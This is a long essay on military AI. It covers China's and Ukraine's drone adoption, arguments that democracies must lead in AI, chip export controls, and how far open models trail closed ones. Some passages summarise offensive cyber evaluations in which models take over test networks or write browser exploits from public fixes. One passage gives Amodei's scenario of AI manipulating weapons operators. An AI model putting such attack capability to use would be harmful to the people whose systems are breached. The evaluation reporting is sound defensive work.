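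### What China has bought and what its officers doubt

China's leaders want military AI. Their 2019 defence white paper said that "intelligent warfare is on the horizon", and Chinese strategists use the word "intelligentized" for war in which AI speeds up every step from reconnaissance to attack. The People's Liberation Army (PLA) displayed uncrewed aircraft, uncrewed submarines and four-legged robots at a parade in Beijing in September 2025.

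Procurement records give a better idea of what the PLA buys. For *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Ryan Fedasiuk and colleagues at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology searched more than 66,000 Chinese military purchases from 2020 and found 343 contracts for AI equipment. The PLA was buying software for navigation and target recognition in drones, as well as for analysing intelligence and predicting when machines would need repair. The researchers estimated that it spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the American military. Many of the suppliers were young private companies. A 2025 study from the same centre looked at 2,857 later award notices and found that state-owned defence groups still led the market, while private companies and universities played important supporting roles. The PLA does seem able to draw on civilian industry. Like police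 tenders, though, the notices don't show whether it can use what it bought.

The reports about DeepSeek have the same weakness. In October 2025 Reuters counted a dozen PLA tenders from that year that mentioned the company's models. The state arms maker Norinco had shown a vehicle that it said used DeepSeek to drive itself at 50 km/h on support missions. Researchers at Xi'an Technological University said their DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, work that would take a team of planners 48 hours. Their test measured speed in a simulation, not the quality of the assessments, which is what a general would care about.

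Chinese officers and defence scholars are often less confident than the parades suggest. Sam Bresnick read 64 Chinese journal articles for *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), another study from the Georgetown centre. The writers worried about too little useful military data, weak networks and sensors, inadequate testing and systems that an enemy could hack or deceive. Some also doubted that commanders could trust AI output. The writers may have exaggerated problems to win funding, and the articles date from 2022 or earlier. But China still lacks combat data, because it has not fought a war since then.

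The PLA's own newspapers have also complained for years about the "five incapables", commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions, make decisions, deploy troops or handle the unexpected. Political commissars share authority with commanders throughout the force. In January 2026 the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, China's most senior general and one of the last in high command to have fought in a war. Xi Jinping may have had good reason to suspect corruption, but officers who watch purge after purge learn not to take risks or deliver bad news. An army needs officers who do both if it is to adapt drones as quickly as Azov did.

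China is the country best placed to build autonomous drones in large numbers, but it has not shown that it can use them well. In a long war, production capacity might matter more than skill. Five drones that each hit 20 percent of the time do as much damage, on average, as one drone that always hits.

### Ukraine's speed and the Pentagon's plan

Ukraine made its Unmanned Systems Forces a separate branch of its military in 2024. The United States, with far more money and most of the leading AI companies, is following about three years later. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). It is meant to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters, and each service will set up a component command (Myers and Tucker, 2026, *Hegseth, service secretaries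 discuss ‘generational change’ of Autonomous Warfare Command*).

A one-page Pentagon memo of 30 November, obtained by Vincent (2026) and reported in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, gives the timetable for the new command. The Pentagon was to instruct the services on career fields for robotics by 4 December and consult Congress on new purchasing powers by the end of the month. It plans to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial operation by 1 October. A new combatant command needs legislation, but the memo's signatories, Owen West and Max Strasiser, wrote that if Congress does not act, the defense secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". The legislature may therefore slow a democracy down less than is assumed in the argument about central direction.

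In an earlier attempt to move quickly, the Pentagon announced its Replicator programme in 2023. It promised thousands of autonomous systems by August 2025 and delivered hundreds. A single headquarters could end duplicated purchases, but it might also slow the small changes that matter most in Ukraine. The Azov officer thought the Americans were mostly handing drones to units without considering how the units would rebuild them.

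Other countries can learn from Ukraine's experience, however. In May 2026 Mykhailo Fedorov, then Ukraine's defence minister, said that partners could train their AI on "real data from a modern war", according to The Insider's *General AI* (2026). A company in Virginia has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to a library for training military models. Schmidt's company tests its products in Ukraine. It has sent the country tens of thousands of its Bumblebee drones, which suggest targets for the operator to choose from, according to Rozouvan (2026), in *Tens of thousands of Perennial Autonomy's Bumblebee V1 UAVs in Ukraine*. The United States can therefore buy or borrow some of what Ukraine learned, and China could presumably get something similar from Russia. But armies can acquire video and software more easily than they can adopt the practice of letting a sergeant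 change the settings.

### Regime type, industry or war

| Country | Regime in 2025 (Gothenburg classes) | Large ground war since 2022 | Separate drone branch or command | AI-guided drones in combat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine | Electoral autocracy | Yes | 2024 | Tens of thousands supplied |
| Russia | Electoral autocracy | Yes | 2025 | Yes, number unknown |
| United States | Electoral democracy | No | Planned for 2027 | No large-scale use known |
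| China | Closed autocracy | No | None known | None known |

The two countries fighting a ground war adopted autonomous drones first, and the two farthest from one are behind, regardless of their type of government. Ukraine and Russia are in the same regime class, so regime class cannot explain why Ukraine was better at software and Russia at volume. Ukraine's volunteer engineers, competing companies and comparatively free military units explain it better. These are features of an open society, and Ukraine has far more of them than Russia.

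Four countries are too few to separate the causes reliably, and earlier wars make this even harder. In 2020 Azerbaijan, an autocracy with oil money, used Turkish and Israeli drones to defeat Armenia, which was more democratic. Iran designed the Shahed under heavy sanctions and with little money. These cases don't suggest that dictatorships are bad at adopting drones, but they don't suggest a special talent for it either, since Azerbaijan bought its drones from Turkey, a NATO member, and Israel, a democracy.

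War experience best explains how quickly armies have adopted AI-guided drones, because only defeat reliably overrides habit. Industry and money determine how many they can build, and China has a large advantage there. Regime type seems to matter mainly because a ruler who fears his own officers can keep them from using good equipment well, though that fear can fade when a war goes badly. If China fought for a year and its junior officers still had no freedom to modify their drones, that would be good evidence for Talmadge's mechanism. If they adapted as fast as Ukraine's, premise 3 would look considerably stronger, because an autocracy would have both the factories and an army able to learn.

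## The argument that democracies must lead in AI

Today's surveillance software still needs officers to answer its alerts, and today's drones need soldiers who can adjust them. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, bases his case for a democratic lead on future systems that might need neither. By "powerful AI" he means a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, works alone for days or weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. In January 2026 Amodei wrote that this "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could be as little as one or two years away. He has developed the argument over three essays, and his company restated it in a policy paper. It runs:

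1. Powerful AI will be the main source of military and economic power.
2. Each generation of AI will help build the next, so a leader may pull further ahead.
3. A regime with powerful AI will no longer need people to carry out its repression.
4. An autocracy in the lead could therefore make its rule permanent at home and impose it abroad.
5. So democracies should deny autocracies the chips, arm themselves with AI, and forbid some uses of it at home.

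In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei imagines a government with 100 million AI geniuses. It could assign 10 million to military strategy, 10 million to drone manufacture and 10 million to weapons research, and still have 70 million left. He thinks a country three years behind in AI that fought such a power might be like medieval swordsmen facing Second World War marines.

Amodei's January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology* names the four uses of AI he fears most. Swarms of millions or billions of armed drones could defeat any army and also follow every citizen. Surveillance could identify disloyal people before they acted. An AI companion that had known someone for years could talk that person into almost any ideology. A "virtual Bismarck" could advise a government on strategy. Amodei would ban domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda outright. He would allow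 autonomous weapons and strategic advice under strict controls, because he thinks democracies need them for defence.

He then ranks the actors who might misuse AI. The Chinese Communist Party comes first, because China combines strong AI with autocracy and a working surveillance state. Democracies that are competitive in AI come second, followed by undemocratic countries that host large data centres, and then AI companies, including his own.

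Amodei's remedy has changed somewhat since October 2024, when he proposed an "entente strategy" in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He credited the name to a then-forthcoming paper from the RAND Corporation, a research institute. A coalition of democracies would secure its chip supply, scale up quickly and block its adversaries' access to chips and chip-making machines. It would use AI to gain military superiority (the stick) and offer the benefits of AI to countries that supported it (the carrot), a little like the American "Atoms for Peace" programme of the 1950s. Rivals would eventually find it better to stop competing and take the offer. At best, he wrote, this might produce an "eternal 1991". In the 2026 version, members would share chips freely and defend one another, but they would also have to reject AI-powered repression themselves.

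Anthropic's *2028* (2026) presents this argument as two scenarios. In the first, Washington tightens export controls and stops Chinese companies from distilling American models, and by 2028 American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead. In the second, Washington does neither, and China's models are only a few months behind, but China gains the overall advantage by putting them to use faster. The second scenario is hard to reconcile with the argument's first step, because if faster adoption can make up for a weaker model, having the best model isn't decisive by itself.

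### Nuclear weapons, countermeasures and speed

Amodei argues that nuclear weapons might not deter an AI-enabled conquest, because powerful AI might find missile submarines, manipulate the people who operate the weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. A takeover through surveillance and propaganda might also never offer a clear moment to retaliate. He admits that all of this may be infeasible, but thinks the stakes are too high to count on it.

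To prevent nuclear retaliation, an attacker would have to destroy every American missile submarine at sea. Suppose there are ten, and the attacker has a 95 percent chance of destroying each one. If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one submarine survives is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. At 99 percent per submarine it is still about 10 percent, and one submarine can destroy many cities. But the attempts might not be independent, because a breakthrough in detection, the kind of discovery Amodei has in mind, could expose every submarine at once. His scenario of a gradual takeover is harder to believe, since he doesn't explain how a foreign government would come to control a country whose police and army it didn't command.

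Another objection is that defences will improve too, with drones to stop drones and better software to stop hackers. Amodei answers that such defences will work only if the defender has comparably powerful AI. He adds that even a stable balance could leave the world divided into autocratic blocs, as in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each government free to repress its own people.

Anthropic expects a regime to field a new AI capability in "weeks, not years". Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who has studied how general-purpose technologies spread, doubts it will happen that fast in his ChinAI newsletter essay *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition*. He found that electricity took decades to change armies, and that its main effects were in communications, transport and logistics rather than in new weapons.

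Recent experience partly supports both views. Azov used its modified Hornets in combat after about a month of testing, though it was adapting a weapon it already had. But the Pentagon's Replicator programme fell far short of its target. Hacking is the strongest example for Anthropic's view because it needs no factories. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025.

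Ding also mocks the changing dates for transformative AI. In January 2025 Amodei expected it in 2026 or 2027, and his company's paper now gives 2028. A slip of a year or two is weak evidence against the forecast, given how much the models have improved since. But the timing matters for policy, because if the military effects take ten years to arrive, China will have time to build its own chip industry, and export controls might do more to speed that up than to preserve a lead.

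### Other versions of the argument

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the military claim more starkly in June 2024. "The Free World Must Prevail," a chapter of his essay *Situational Awareness*, compares a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army, but the coalition destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks in a 100-hour ground war and lost 31 of its own. The political scientist Stephen Biddle has argued that the result was so lopsided because Iraqi mistakes exposed Iraq's forces to the coalition's better weapons, so technology alone may not have been enough to produce it.

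Aschenbrenner also gives a reason to fear permanent dictatorship that doesn't assume Western values are correct. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so he wants a world where people can still discover and correct their errors. A ruler with an obedient robot police force could permanently end that process.

Aschenbrenner and Amodei disagree about where China is weak. Amodei calls chips and chip-making tools the greatest bottleneck. Aschenbrenner expected China to make good enough chips and to build power stations faster than the United States, so he worried more about theft. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) quotes his warning that American labs would leak key breakthroughs to the Chinese Communist Party within 12 to 24 months. He also expected the US government to take over the leading labs. Dubach, in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, finds that Aschenbrenner's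 forecasts have held up better for computing and energy than for politics. Washington has made commercial deals and loosened export controls.

OpenAI's version of the argument puts more weight on spreading the technology. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, argued in *The Washington Post* in July 2024 that the world had to choose between an authoritarian AI future and one led by the United States and its allies. In 2025 the company began offering to help governments build data centres for what it called democratic AI. The first partner it announced was the United Arab Emirates, which holds no multiparty elections. Amodei urges caution about building very large data centres in such countries because their governments could seize them.

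The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 argues for American leadership in AI on grounds that have little to do with democracy. According to the text in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2025), the United States is racing for "global dominance", and whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set the world's standards. The preamble, quoted by Computer Weekly, calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". To achieve this, the White House planned to sell complete packages of chips, models and software to "America's friends and allies", who need not be democracies.

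Amodei rejects the idea that selling chips to China could be part of such a victory, comparing it to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. But Anthropic supports exporting American AI to other countries, so its dispute with the plan's supporters is mainly about China. *AI Exports and the Dream of a “Tech West”* (Fedasiuk, 2026) likewise argues that America should export its computing power, but not to China. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) favors selective limits on trade and warns that a broad break with China's economy would cost American companies more than $1 trillion in sales over a decade.

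In *The Technological Republic* (2025), Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, and Nicholas Zamiska argue that Silicon Valley owes a debt to the country that made it rich and should build weapons for it. This is the traditional case for deterrence, applied to software. It doesn't require powerful AI and would hold even if AI never learned to improve itself, but it gives much less support to the claim that a small lead could be decisive.

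### Whether a lead would reduce repression in China

Anthropic writes that surveillance technology in Xinjiang enabled repression "at a scale that humans alone could not achieve". But the surveillance there also relied on a huge staff, and Stalin's police carried out mass terror with card files and telephones. China has already done much of what supporters of this argument warn about, using software far less advanced than frontier AI.

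Denying China chips would hardly affect the reading of messages. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it reads, so the number of chips a censor needs is roughly

chips = 2 × P × T / F

where P is the number of parameters, T is the number of tokens to be read each second, and F is the number of operations a chip performs each second. Suppose 1.4 billion people each write 100 messages a day, with 30 tokens in each. That comes to 49 million tokens a second. A small model with 7 billion parameters could read them all on about 1,700 chips, if each managed 400 trillion operations a second, or 40 percent of the peak speed of Nvidia's H100. A censor with weaker Chinese chips would simply need more of them.

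Studying everybody closely would take far more computing power. A model that uses 100 billion parameters for each token would need around 270,000 such chips to process a million tokens about every person each month. Export controls might therefore delay this kind of surveillance, which is closer to what Amodei fears, while barely affecting ordinary censorship. These inputs are guesses, but the two results differ so much that the conclusion should hold even if the guesses are considerably wrong.

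A lead could also undermine censorship. Amodei hopes that democracies will offer AI services that autocracies can't block. Every dissident might then get AI advice as skilled as that of Srđa Popović, who helped bring down Slobodan Milošević in Serbia. But dissidents couldn't connect to these services if their government cut off the internet, as Iran's did in January 2026.

The carrot has a similar weakness. Surveillance is the last thing a ruler will give up if he believes it keeps him in power, whatever the coalition offers in return. The offer might appeal more to governments that haven't yet committed themselves, such as the weak democracies that buy Chinese cameras when they face unrest.

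Aschenbrenner's own example shows how little the stick of military victory can do for people inside a dictatorship. Weeks after the coalition crushed Saddam Hussein's army in 1991, its remnants put down uprisings in the south and north of Iraq, killing tens of thousands. Saddam ruled for another 12 years. The Soviet Union imposed communist governments across Eastern Europe between 1945 and 1949, while only the United States had nuclear weapons. In both cases the stronger side could have done more but judged the likely losses too great. A coalition that led in AI would face the same choice with China, which has nuclear weapons.

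Amodei writes that AI-enabled totalitarianism may be the default outcome within China, and that the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer from it. A democratic lead would mainly protect people elsewhere, by preventing conquest or coercion. To show that they need this protection, advocates of a lead would have to show that China wants to dominate other countries, which doesn't follow from how it treats its own people. Its threats against Taiwan are evidence of aggressive aims, but not of plans for world conquest. Aschenbrenner admits that he doesn't know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions.

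Ding objects to the further claim that Chinese success would entrench repression around the world. He thinks it repeats, in reverse, the mistake of those who expected the internet to spread democracy.

### Which democracies

The word "democracies" accurately describes the chip supply chain. The most advanced chips depend on companies in the United States, Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, so no embargo can work unless several governments take part. The word is much less accurate for the models. In the scenario Anthropic wants, a few labs lead at the frontier, and "all are based in the US".

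The other democracies would then depend on decisions made in Washington. They experienced this in June 2026, when a US order on foreign users, which made no exception for allies, led Anthropic to shut off its two best models. Rasser (2026) reports in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that the models were unavailable worldwide for 18 days. If members of a coalition can lose access to AI overnight, the coalition gives them little of the control over it that its supporters promise to democracies.

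American democracy is also less secure than the argument requires, as the country's fall in the Gothenburg ratings suggests. Amodei himself writes that safeguards are eroding in some democracies, and he wants new laws to limit what his government can do with AI. If Congress doesn't pass them, export controls and military contracts will still go ahead, and the government will have the weapons without those legal limits. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Zvi Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei about denying chips to China, but says the United States is presumably the country most likely to use AI to impose its will on others. He also finds it curious that Amodei ranks AI companies only fourth among the actors that might do this.

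### Who profits from the policies

Anthropic published its paper in May 2026, during President Trump's visit to China, according to ThePrint's *Anthropic paints two pictures of AI in 2028* (2026). The Chinese state press replied that the company was lobbying for itself. Science and Technology Daily's *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026) points out that export controls would hold back cheaper competitors, while American export promotion would win Anthropic customers abroad. According to the newspaper, Anthropic's models cost dozens of times more to use than DeepSeek's.

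The newspaper speaks for a government that wants the chips, but the conflict of interest is real, and other advocates have one too. Palantir sells targeting software. Aschenbrenner launched an AI investment fund alongside his essay, according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*. On the other side, Nvidia argues against tight controls and makes money from every chip it sells to China.

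Anthropic's main answer is that it gives up business for the sake of security. Chhabra (2025) testified to the Senate for the company that it was the only leading AI developer to refuse service to firms anywhere whose majority owners are in places such as China. The company loses some sales through this policy, but the policy also makes its models harder for competitors to copy. Its break with the Pentagon over military use of its models is better evidence of sincerity, because it lost a large customer. Its call for a law that would let the government block the release of unsafe models, including its own, is also better evidence.

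A company's sincerity or self-interest doesn't determine whether it is right. The conflict of interest matters most for claims that outsiders can't check. The case for urgency depends heavily on two such claims, about how close powerful AI is and how much AI now speeds up the work inside a lab.

### Defence, parity and dominance

Someone who accepts the danger could conclude that democracies need defence, parity or dominance. Defence means having AI good enough to make an attack fail. Parity means having AI about as good as a rival's, and dominance means having such a large advantage that the rival couldn't defend itself against them.

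The gap between the capability democracies need for defence and the capability they need for dominance depends on how hard it is to defend. Let A be the democracies' AI capability and B their rival's, and suppose a defender can hold out with a fraction d of the attacker's capability. The democracies can then defend themselves if A/B is at least d, and they have dominance if A/B is greater than 1/d.

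| Capability a defender needs (d) | A/B needed for defence | A/B needed for dominance | Result at parity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the attacker's | 0.5 | more than 2 | Both sides are safe |
| The same as the attacker's | 1 | more than 1 | Both are safe, but any lead exposes the follower |
| 1.5 times the attacker's | 1.5 | more than 0.67 | Neither side is safe |

Democracies can be safe even when they are somewhat behind if defence is easy, but if attack is easy, they can be safe only by being far enough ahead to threaten the rival, and the rival will reason in the same way. Amodei assumes that only comparably powerful AI can provide a defence, which justifies parity. To justify a large lead, he needs the second step of his argument, that AI will speed up its own development.

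That step has some mathematical force. If capability doubles every D months, a lead of L months gives a capability ratio of

A/B = 2^(L/D)

If AI capability doubles every year, a six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as the follower. If AI research speeds up until capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader 64 times as capable. A follower can therefore become defenceless without falling further behind in time. Even at the slower pace, the 12- to 24-month lead that Anthropic wants would make the leader two to four times as capable, which is enough for dominance if a defender needs more than half the attacker's capability.

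The formula assumes that the follower can't shorten its delay by copying, and that military strength rises in step with AI capability. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, disputes the second assumption. He accepts that democracies need enough capability to deter attacks and defend themselves, but asks how a small lead in models becomes military domination when factories, energy, minerals and alliances also matter. A country strong in these could hold out with much weaker AI, so d would be lower.

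Most published versions of the argument recommend a larger lead than their reasons support. The Action Plan calls for dominance, and Karp wants America and its allies to keep exclusive control of the best military AI. Amodei's 2024 essay calls for "robust military superiority", and his 2026 essay for "predominance". But his main reason is the danger that democracies will be overpowered, and a defence or parity would remove that danger unless AI progress accelerates sharply.

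The choice also affects what China does. Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that the entente strategy is fundamentally flawed and contrary to American security interests. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that Beijing will never agree to slow down if the deal keeps it permanently in second place. It might accept a deal that left both sides able to defend themselves, but that balance is possible only if defence is easy enough, and nobody has measured whether it is.

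## How large the American lead over China is and what it buys

Several groups have measured how far the United States is ahead of China, and they get very different answers depending on whether they count chips, compare models or look at who uses them. Nobody has measured how hard it is to defend against powerful AI.

### Chips

The gap is widest in chips. Anthropic cites an analysis of company roadmaps which found that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce 4 percent as much processing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Huawei could fall behind this quickly even while increasing its output. The research group Epoch AI estimates that the amount of AI computing capacity added worldwide grows about 2.5-fold a year (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). If Nvidia's output grows at that rate, Huawei could raise its own by a quarter and still drop from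 4 to 2 percent of Nvidia's.

Outsiders have to guess at Huawei's production. In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler, the US export controls chief, told Congress that the company could make at most 200,000 advanced AI chips that year. Three months later, Bloomberg reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 of its leading chip in 2026, roughly double its 2025 output. That would imply about 300,000 in 2025, well above Kessler's ceiling. But even if the roadmap analysis underestimates Huawei's production by a factor of three, the company would make only 12 percent as much as Nvidia in 2026.

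China also has foreign chips. By Epoch AI's count, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, a ratio of seven to one. A study that Anthropic cites puts the ratio at 11 to one if Washington tightens its export controls.

Some of China's chips arrive illegally. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. If a server with eight chips costs $300,000 to $400,000, that is 50,000 to 67,000 chips. Chinese companies also rent chips abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance train their best models on American chips in South-East Asian data centres, according to a Financial Times report cited by Anthropic. A count of chips by country leaves these out of China's total, because it is based on where a chip is rather than who uses it.

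Renting was legal because American law covered the sale of chips but not their remote use. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 now requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Moonshot, a leading Chinese AI company, expects the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses remote access entirely, according to unnamed sources cited in the Business Times article *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). The rule is too new for its effects to be known.

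### Models

To express a gap between models in months, researchers take the follower's best score on a test and look up when the leader first reached it. Let K(t) be the best score of any open-weight model by day t, and F(s) the best score of any closed model by day s. Then

lag(t) = t − (the first day s on which F(s) ≥ K(t))

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) applied this method to an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. On 3 December the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The lag had been 64 days when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November, and it grows by a day every day until a better open model appears. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports that Moonshot had been selling access to the model since 23 October, so its lag at first release was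 only 52 days.

Under this method, a small gap in score can become a long lag, because the leader's score rises in jumps. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, scored only 14 points below Kimi but was 177 days behind.

The size of the measured lead also depends on the test. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in 2026 on an index that combines many benchmarks. *How far behind are open models?* found a lag of 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks but 8 to 10 on private ones. The likely reason is that developers can train on public questions or very similar ones, so the private figures are probably closer to the truth.

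In hacking, open models are further behind than Raschka's general figure suggests. Barry's October 2026 analysis for Epoch AI, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, bases its estimate on GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested its predecessor, GLM-5.2, on a simulated company network of about 20 computers. A full attack on the network has 32 steps and would take an expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as a Claude model released nearly seven months earlier. On shorter tasks it was four months behind. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* therefore puts the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

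Unreleased models could make the real gap larger or smaller. Anthropic has three, from August, September and November 2026, and the last is much more capable than anything it sells, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). But Chinese companies keep some of their best models private too. Moonshot deliberately reduced Kimi's ability to write working exploits before releasing it (Maier, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, 2026). Part of the gap in hacking ability is therefore the result of Moonshot's choice, and the company may still have the more dangerous version.

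### Use

If two countries have equally good models and one has seven times the computing power, that country can run seven times as many copies. Test scores don't show this advantage, but it may be the most important one if wars or research come to depend on millions of AI agents working at once.

Chinese models are popular even in the United States, mostly because they are cheap. One technology executive told Axios (*AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency*, 2026) that cheaper models can cost up to 50 times less for routine tasks. AISI paid about $85 for one long hacking run with Claude, and estimated $46 for GLM-5.2 and $1.19 for a DeepSeek model that performed worse. In November 2026, The Record reported that the Republican chairs of two House committees had named Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the American users of Chinese models. Anthropic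 says businesses still use open Chinese models less than closed ones. This evidence is about commerce, and there is no comparable measure of how much each side's army or police use AI.

### How followers copy

Companies that distil a rival's model often send their questions through accounts that hide who is asking. The answers save them much of the work of finding or writing good training examples, and better examples may account for a lot of AI progress. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained models with different combinations of the public data and public methods of each year from 2019 to 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better methods made it 3.7 times as efficient. They didn't test distilled answers, and their models were tiny by current standards, so this is only indirect evidence about distillation.

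Outsiders cannot distil a model until the lab that built it gives someone access. A lab that keeps a model to itself for three months adds three months to its lead but loses three months of sales.

People disagree about how much Chinese labs depend on distillation. American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and for more than two months no Chinese company released a flagship model, which many people took as confirmation of that dependence. Moonshot then released Kimi K3.1 Pro and credited its own design work. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, 佘 (2026) calls the model the most direct counterexample to the idea that Chinese models rely entirely on distillation. But according to Maier, Kimi K3.1 Pro has the same base as the model before it, with more training. Moonshot could also have used answers it had collected from American models earlier. The next model it trains from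 scratch will be a better test of how much it depends on distillation.

Open weights help followers even more, since they don't have to train anything. The best open models are Chinese, so most of the benefit goes to countries other than China. Kimi K3.1 Pro has around 3 trillion parameters. At half a byte each, they would fit in the memory of 19 Nvidia H100 chips, which even a poor government could buy or rent. An American lead over China therefore does little to keep other autocracies from using AI that is a few months old.

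### What better algorithms mean for chip controls

Chip controls work best if better models come from bigger training runs. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, casts some doubt on this in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He writes that algorithmic progress, or getting more capability from the same amount of computing, has dominated the growth of AI capabilities in recent years. Most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Seven months earlier, an Anthropic policy paper had argued for chip controls partly on the ground that most gains had historically come from more compute. Both statements can be true of different periods, but Kaplan's matters more for policy because it describes recent years.

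A chip that performs 400 trillion operations a second would take about 8,000 years to perform 10^26 operations, while 50,000 such chips would take 58 days. If the charges in the Supermicro case are accurate, the servers in that case alone could train a model on the scale of most Claude models in about two months.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls this "really bad news" for plans that rely on monitoring large computing clusters. Another user replied that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's very best models to have used more.

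Labs still need chips to discover algorithms, because they have to try many ideas to find a good one. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Some algorithms also help mainly in large training runs. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) imagines a method that makes small runs 1.1 times as efficient and large ones 4 times as efficient. A lab with few chips would gain less from that method even if it learned about it immediately.

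A rough calculation shows how little of the chip gap has turned into a model gap. Suppose algorithms become g times as efficient each year, and a follower has the same algorithms as the leader but only 1/k of the compute for its largest training run. It can match the leader's present model after

t = ln k / ln g years

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) puts g at about 6. At that rate, a follower with one-seventh of the leader's compute would be 13 months behind, and one with 4 percent would be 22 months behind, which is about the lead Anthropic wants. But the measured lags of three to seven months correspond to a compute disadvantage of only 1.6 to 2.8 times. Chinese labs must therefore be putting an unusually large share of their chips into a few training runs, using chips abroad, or making up the difference by copying and good research, and they are probably doing all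 three. Stricter controls could therefore widen the gap considerably if they stopped the workarounds.

A month of lead may also become worth more if AI speeds up AI research, as Anthropic expects. The evidence for such a speed-up is mostly secret. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the testing organisation METR found most informative when it examined the company's research, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

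### What a few months are worth in hacking

Cyber capability is the best current example of a valuable lead. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to take over AISI's small, weakly defended test network. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that by 1 December both OpenAI models had taken over its hardest network in every completed run, GPT-6.2 Astra at a median cost of $168. The test was easier than a real attack, since nobody was defending the network and a setup error gave the models extra access, but an OpenAI model from earlier in the year had never succeeded.

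AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) found that Kimi, an open model, matched Mythos, a closed model from June, on three new test networks, although neither could complete the hardest one. Anyone with enough chips could therefore download and run a model with that level of skill about five months after a closed model reached it. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, so if the usual gap of four to seven months holds, an open model will match it between January and April 2027.

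Defenders can use those months to repair their software. Suppose they fix half of the remaining flaws every H months, and the lead is L months. The share of flaws still open when attackers catch up is 2^(−L/H):

| Lead | Half fixed every month | Half fixed every 3 months | Half fixed every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 13% | 50% | 84% |
| 6 months | 2% | 25% | 71% |
| 12 months | under 0.1% | 6% | 50% |
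| 24 months | under 0.1% | 0.4% | 25% |

A browser that updates itself gets nearly all the benefit of a six-month lead, while a hospital with ten-year-old equipment gets very little and would gain more from faster repairs than from a longer lead.

Security fixes carry a risk because they show attackers where the flaw was. In an October 2026 experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM-5.3 used Firefox fixes that were public but had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of the browser, for about $1,000 each. So many serious flaws were disclosed that month that people called it "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes strained emergency teams but sees this as a sign that the system is working. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, had argued in June that open models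 made it impossible to reserve such skills for well-meaning users. That seems right in the long run, but Mozilla, which makes Firefox, benefited from its early access to Mythos Preview.

### The weaknesses in cryptography

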